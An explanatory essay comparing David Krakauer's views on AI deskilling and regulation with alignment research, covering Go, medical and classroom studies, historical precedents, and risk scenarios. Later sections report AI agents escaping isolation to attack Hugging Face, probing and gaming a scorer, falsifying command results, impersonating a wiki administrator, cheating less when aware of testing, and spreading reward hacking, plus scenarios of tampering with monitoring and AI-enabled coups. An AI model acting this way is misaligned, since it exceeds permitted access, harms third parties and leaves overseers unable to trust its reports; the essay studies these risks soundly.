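In 2016, soon after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Krakauer put it among the competitive artifacts. He said on Waking Up that the program was opaque even to its designers and "replaces our ability to reason about the game". But in the November 2026 Nautilus essay, he and Christopher Kempes wrote that chess engines had become "coaches rather than replacements". Top grandmasters study with them and then play their own moves.

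The essay's figure of 150 million Chess.com members measures the game's popularity, not how well people play. Research on Go does show that players improved. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program estimated how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves were more often good.

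Professionals play tournament games without a computer, so this comes close to Krakauer's own test. After using the tool, the players performed better without it than they had before. The study has no control group of professionals who never saw an AI game, so other changes in training may have contributed. But the result contradicts what he said in 2016 and supports what he wrote in 2026.

It also suggests that the distinction depends on how people use a tool, not on the tool itself. A Go player who copies a program's moves in an online game learns very little, while one who studies the same moves after losing may learn a lot. An essay in The Generalist applies Krakauer's label to consumer chatbots, arguing that they are meant to spare people the work of thinking. Go programs were not built to teach either. They were useful for learning because players had to compete without them and so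 had every reason to study, whereas few drivers have a similar reason to learn a route.

### What doctors and students lost

A 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues provides evidence that professionals can lose a skill to AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. In the next three months, they used the tool for some patients and not for others. Among patients they examined without it, the rate was about a fifth lower, at 22.4 percent, as Cash and colleagues report.

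Patients in the second period were randomly assigned to have the AI or not, but the evidence for lost skill comes from a non-random comparison between the two periods. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. Even if the tool caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive when it was off without losing the ability to spot an adenoma. Attention might return within days, whereas a lost skill would take retraining. The study did not remove the tool for good and follow the doctors afterwards, so it cannot show whether the loss lasts.

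A randomized trial gives firmer evidence about learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey math practice problems. One group worked without AI, another had an ordinary chatbot that would solve the problems, and a third had a version designed to give hints instead of answers. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48 percent better than the group without AI, and the hint group scored 127 percent better. Then everyone took a test without AI. The chatbot group scored 17 percent worse than the group that had practiced without AI, while the hint group did about as well as that group.

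The trial measured weaker learning rather than the loss of a skill, because the mathematics was new to everyone. Students who used the plain chatbot may well have learned something, but less than they would have by working alone. The version that gave hints avoided this harm, but the large advantage its users had during practice disappeared in the test. By Krakauer's standard, it was a better tool than the plain chatbot, but students learned no more with it than with pencil and paper.

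Cash and colleagues describe a similar result for knowledge. Participants learned about a topic through either Google or an AI summary, then had to advise a friend without using any technology. Those who used the AI spent less time learning, learned less, and gave shorter and less helpful advice, probably because Google users had to open several pages and combine the information themselves, which the AI did for its users.

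However, preliminary studies in the same review found that people who got feedback from an AI, or used its writing as an example to imitate, did better afterwards without it. In *Is AI making us dumber?*, written for Science News, Rosen (2026) similarly concludes from the research that AI weakens learning when it replaces effort, and that tools that guide people may help them keep their skills.

Some of the evidence cited for deskilling doesn't test it. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* mentions law students who made more critical errors when they used chatbots, but bad answers from the chatbot could explain this as easily as lost skill. It also describes a survey in which office workers said AI made tasks feel easier and that they left more of the problem-solving to it. The survey shows that people hand over mental work, which is the first step in Krakauer's argument,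 but not that they can no longer do the work themselves.

The same article describes a kind of loss that none of these experiments could detect. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says that experienced programmers often work faster and better with AI, while younger ones lose the chance to learn by working alongside them. In that case no individual forgets anything, and the skill becomes scarce only when the experienced programmers retire, so studies that last a few months would miss it.

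## Where he and alignment researchers disagree and agree

Krakauer and alignment researchers disagree most about regulation. He thinks society can handle AI much as it handled cars and genetic engineering, while the researchers doubt that people can learn by trial and error when a failure would kill everyone. They agree more about how AI might cause harm. Neither argument depends on a machine that hates people, and some researchers who study existential risk now describe a catastrophe that begins with people handing tasks to machines, as does the danger Krakauer describes.

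### Whether past technologies are a guide

On The Jim Rutt Show in July 2023, Krakauer offered four precedents for regulating AI. Biologists who had learned to splice DNA met at Asilomar in California in the 1970s and voluntarily held back from risky experiments. CRISPR, a newer gene-editing tool, is legal in the United States, but drugs developed with it need approval. President Truman had a plan for managing nuclear materials by 1946, a year after the first bomb test, and treaties followed in the 1960s. Deaths per mile driven fell by 95 percent in a century, thanks to traffic lights, seat belts and driving tests. Krakauer concluded that small rules that few people object to can reduce real risks. He called the proposals for AI "super Draconian", without naming any.

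The road figures mostly support Krakauer. Deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States fell 95 percent, from about 24 in 1921 to about 1.3 in 2023. Both he and Rutt were wrong about the yearly total, which was about 41,000 in 2023. Krakauer's 50,000 was close to the peak of the early 1970s, and Rutt's 25,000 to 30,000 is lower than the total for any year since the 1940s. The 2023 total is about three times that of 1921 because Americans drive far more. The rules also took decades and met resistance. Federal safety standards for cars began only in 1966, and the fight over airbags reached the Supreme Court in 1983.

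The nuclear example weakens Krakauer's argument. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that made it, and allowed the death penalty for passing on secrets with intent to harm the country. Companies could not own reactors until 1954 or nuclear fuel until 1964. Requiring a license to train large AI models would be mild by comparison. Even with these measures, four other countries had the bomb by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

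Krakauer also said the biologists managed without regulation, but this was true only at first. In July 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and the suspension lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975 replaced it with safety precautions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, issued detailed guidelines for the laboratories it paid for. These banned some experiments and required special containment for others. The institutes relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

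This is an attractive model for AI, but it includes a pause. The biologists stopped for seven months, though the technique had not hurt anyone. The best-known proposal when Krakauer spoke, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. His complaint better fits Yudkowsky, who wanted an indefinite worldwide shutdown and was willing to see air strikes on data centers that defied it.

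In the four examples, the rules were mild where a single accident could do only limited damage, and severe for the one technology that could destroy cities. Krakauer and alignment researchers disagree about how bad an AI failure could get, and until people agree on that, they can't use these precedents to decide how strict AI rules should be.

#### Rutt's reply

Rutt then argued the other side, saying that AI was moving much faster than the car or even the bomb had, and that nobody knew what GPT-5 or GPT-6 would be able to do. He put the cost of the bomb at about $300 billion in today's money, compared with a few million dollars to build a language model from scratch and $1,000 to adapt an existing one. He added that the methods were public and that Meta's Llama model had already "escaped confinement". But he also partly supported Krakauer. He said language models might be close to the limit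 of their improvement, and that people had once feared nanotechnology would destroy the world, which had not happened even though, as far as he knew, nobody regulated it.

Rutt was right about the speed, and language models have improved enormously since 2023. His point about cost is weaker, because the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and the most capable AI models cost far more than a few million dollars. Soares said on The Great Simplification that training one takes a data center visible from space that uses as much electricity as a city, so a company would struggle to hide it. In this respect a leading model is more like enriched uranium than CRISPR, which Rutt said anyone could do in a basement for $50,000. Once trained, though, a model is a file that people can copy, so strict rules would have to apply before its release.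 The nanotechnology example is weak evidence either way, since nobody built the self-copying machines people feared.

#### When a failure could be the last

Cars became safer because each crash killed only a few people and left evidence for engineers to study. This method fails if the first serious accident leaves nobody alive to learn from it, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear from a superintelligence. Governments tried to prevent nuclear war by reasoning about it in advance instead of waiting to learn from one.

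To explain why he gives no dates for superintelligence, Soares mentioned the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later realized that the world was headed for ruin, though he could not have said in which year. The example is also relevant to Krakauer's request for "empirical precedent as opposed to science fiction prognostication", because Szilard's reasoning was neither. It shows that a person can foresee a danger from theory before there are any accidents to count.

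Krakauer's approach could still work if smaller failures come first and people notice them. A failure of this kind happened in July 2026.

### Whether the danger needs a rogue agent

OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported for METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents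 hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. They could already produce the correct answer to any exercise, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the answers would have passed. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, and some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. At least 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified command results, though all the cases they saw were small tests.

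Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool the scorer. But other agents did impersonate people in 2026. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and copied its administrator's username, replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

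Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it misleadingly makes software sound human. The word fits the Hugging Face agents badly if it means pursuing aims of their own, because OpenAI had set them to achieve a passing score. But alignment researchers had warned about behavior like this, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Nobody asked the agents to attack another company, but they went after passwords, access and control over records because these were useful for getting the score.

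#### How often agents cheat

The Hugging Face attack was extreme, but cheating by AI agents is common. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rates are averages over 25 scenarios. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

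| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The low rates are encouraging, and they support the view of the more hopeful alignment researchers, who think developers can find such faults and train them away. But a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covered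 only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Cheating also spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among those that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Krakauer's field is the study of systems like this, and testing one agent at a time would miss much of the problem.

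#### Why this is not evidence of extinction

These findings show that AI systems can do harm that nobody intended, without hatred, consciousness or superintelligence, but not that AI will kill everyone. The agents at Hugging Face had a narrow aim and never found a general way to fool the scorer. They depended on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded as their runs ended and Hugging Face cut off their access. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI described the main model involved as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release.

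Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion. She wrote in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. These agents might then tamper with the company's monitoring and recruit newer models while the company handed over more and more of its work. Once governments and armies depended on the same systems, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

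The early steps resemble things agents have already done, but the later ones are conjecture. Cotra herself says the agents in July were not pursuing a long-term plan. One reader of her essay asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines without an internet connection. Requiring this would be the kind of small, unobjectionable rule Krakauer recommends, and it might well have prevented the attack.

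A rule like this is harder to apply to agents in ordinary use, because they often need internet access. It also helps only if someone notices when agents break it, and OpenAI did not notice in time. Cotra worries that later groups of agents will hide better, so this may be the last clear warning. Whether people can learn enough about AI from accidents therefore depends partly on how well they can still see what the machines are doing.

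### How dependence could become an existential risk

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever plots against people or escapes containment. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to serve.

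AI could remove that need one job at a time. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and a company or country that refuses may lose to a competitor that doesn't. As AI does more of the work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Governments funded by oil revenue are an existing example, since they depend less on taxes and often give their citizens less say. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in others. People with little economic power find it harder to influence politics, and so harder to get laws that would protect their economic position. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, which counts as an existential catastrophe even if people survive, and that people might eventually lose the means to survive.

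Krakauer would recognize the first step in this account, in which people willingly hand over tasks, but he worries about what happens to a person's mind, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about bargaining power. Complementary tools would not prevent that loss of power, because a worker could keep every skill and still lose all influence once a machine does the same job for less.

Krakauer's remedy of ignoring much of the technology therefore looks weaker. It may protect one person's judgement, but it does nothing about a labor market or an army that no longer needs people. A company that ignored AI might go bankrupt. This kind of disempowerment calls for collective rules, perhaps stricter ones than Krakauer would like.

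The argument is not conclusive. If AI systems do what people ask, people could use them to spot the problem early, and voters could share out the profits of automation while they still have power. Much depends on whether competition between companies and countries would leave time for either. That is less certain than whether people will hand over tasks to AI, which they are already doing.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt came closer to this argument than Krakauer did. He described an "idiocracy risk", named after the comedy film *Idiocracy*, in which people stop acquiring intellectual skills as machines take over one task after another, and eventually forget how to do almost everything. He compared this to how few Americans could now grow their own food or make their own clothes. Krakauer did not take up the idea.

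### Power in a few hands

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, worry about people using AI to seize power. They point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to overthrow a government has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and that coups often fail when enough of them refuse. A leader with AI systems that could do those jobs would need far fewer people to cooperate.

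Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly build a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could secretly train a hidden loyalty into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. They recommend that AI systems obey the law rather than an individual, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have exclusive use of the strongest ones.

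The AI in such a coup could be perfectly aligned with its user, so solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger and might increase it, since an obedient machine never refuses an order. This supports Krakauer's view that a hostile superintelligence is not the only thing to worry about. But he mainly objects to people willingly giving up choices, whereas a coup takes choices away without consent. Rutt mentioned a similar danger on the podcast, China's use of AI to track Uyghurs, and thought it was serious but probably not existential. That danger could become existential if AI allowed a regime to make itself permanent.

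The Forethought paper also points to a problem with the nuclear precedent. A government monopoly like the one of 1946 would make it easier to stop a reckless developer, but it would also put the most powerful AI in very few hands. People who mainly fear a misaligned superintelligence therefore have reason to want tight central control, while those who mainly fear a coup have reason to want control spread more widely. Outside checks on AI companies would help with both dangers.

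### Whether deskilled people could oversee AI

Nate Hagens, who interviewed Soares on The Great Simplification, listed "cognitive atrophy" among his worries about AI but called extinction a different class of problem. The two differ in scale, but atrophy could contribute to the risk of extinction. People who have lost the habit of checking a machine's work, or never learned to do the work themselves, may be worse at noticing when it goes wrong. An AI system that cheats or hides its actions would then be harder to catch.

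This link is an inference. Cotra describes growing dependence on AI as a step toward a takeover, but she writes about companies handing over work, not people losing skills. None of the studies of doctors and students tested whether relying on AI made people worse at supervising it.

The Hugging Face investigation does show how much oversight already depends on AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They delegated because there was far too much to read, not because they had lost the ability to read transcripts. They still needed enough skill to recognize when the AI agents were wrong, and in several cases they found tampering that the automated search had missed.

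Supervising AI is a job for specialists, who could keep up their skills by practicing without it, as pilots train for autopilot failures. AI might even improve their skills, as it did for professional Go players. The greater risk may be that too few new specialists learn the work, because AI has taken over the simpler tasks beginners used to practice on. If a system became far more capable than any human, even the best-trained supervisors might not understand what it was doing. Human skill would matter most before that point, while people can still find a system's faults and decide whether to make AI more capable.
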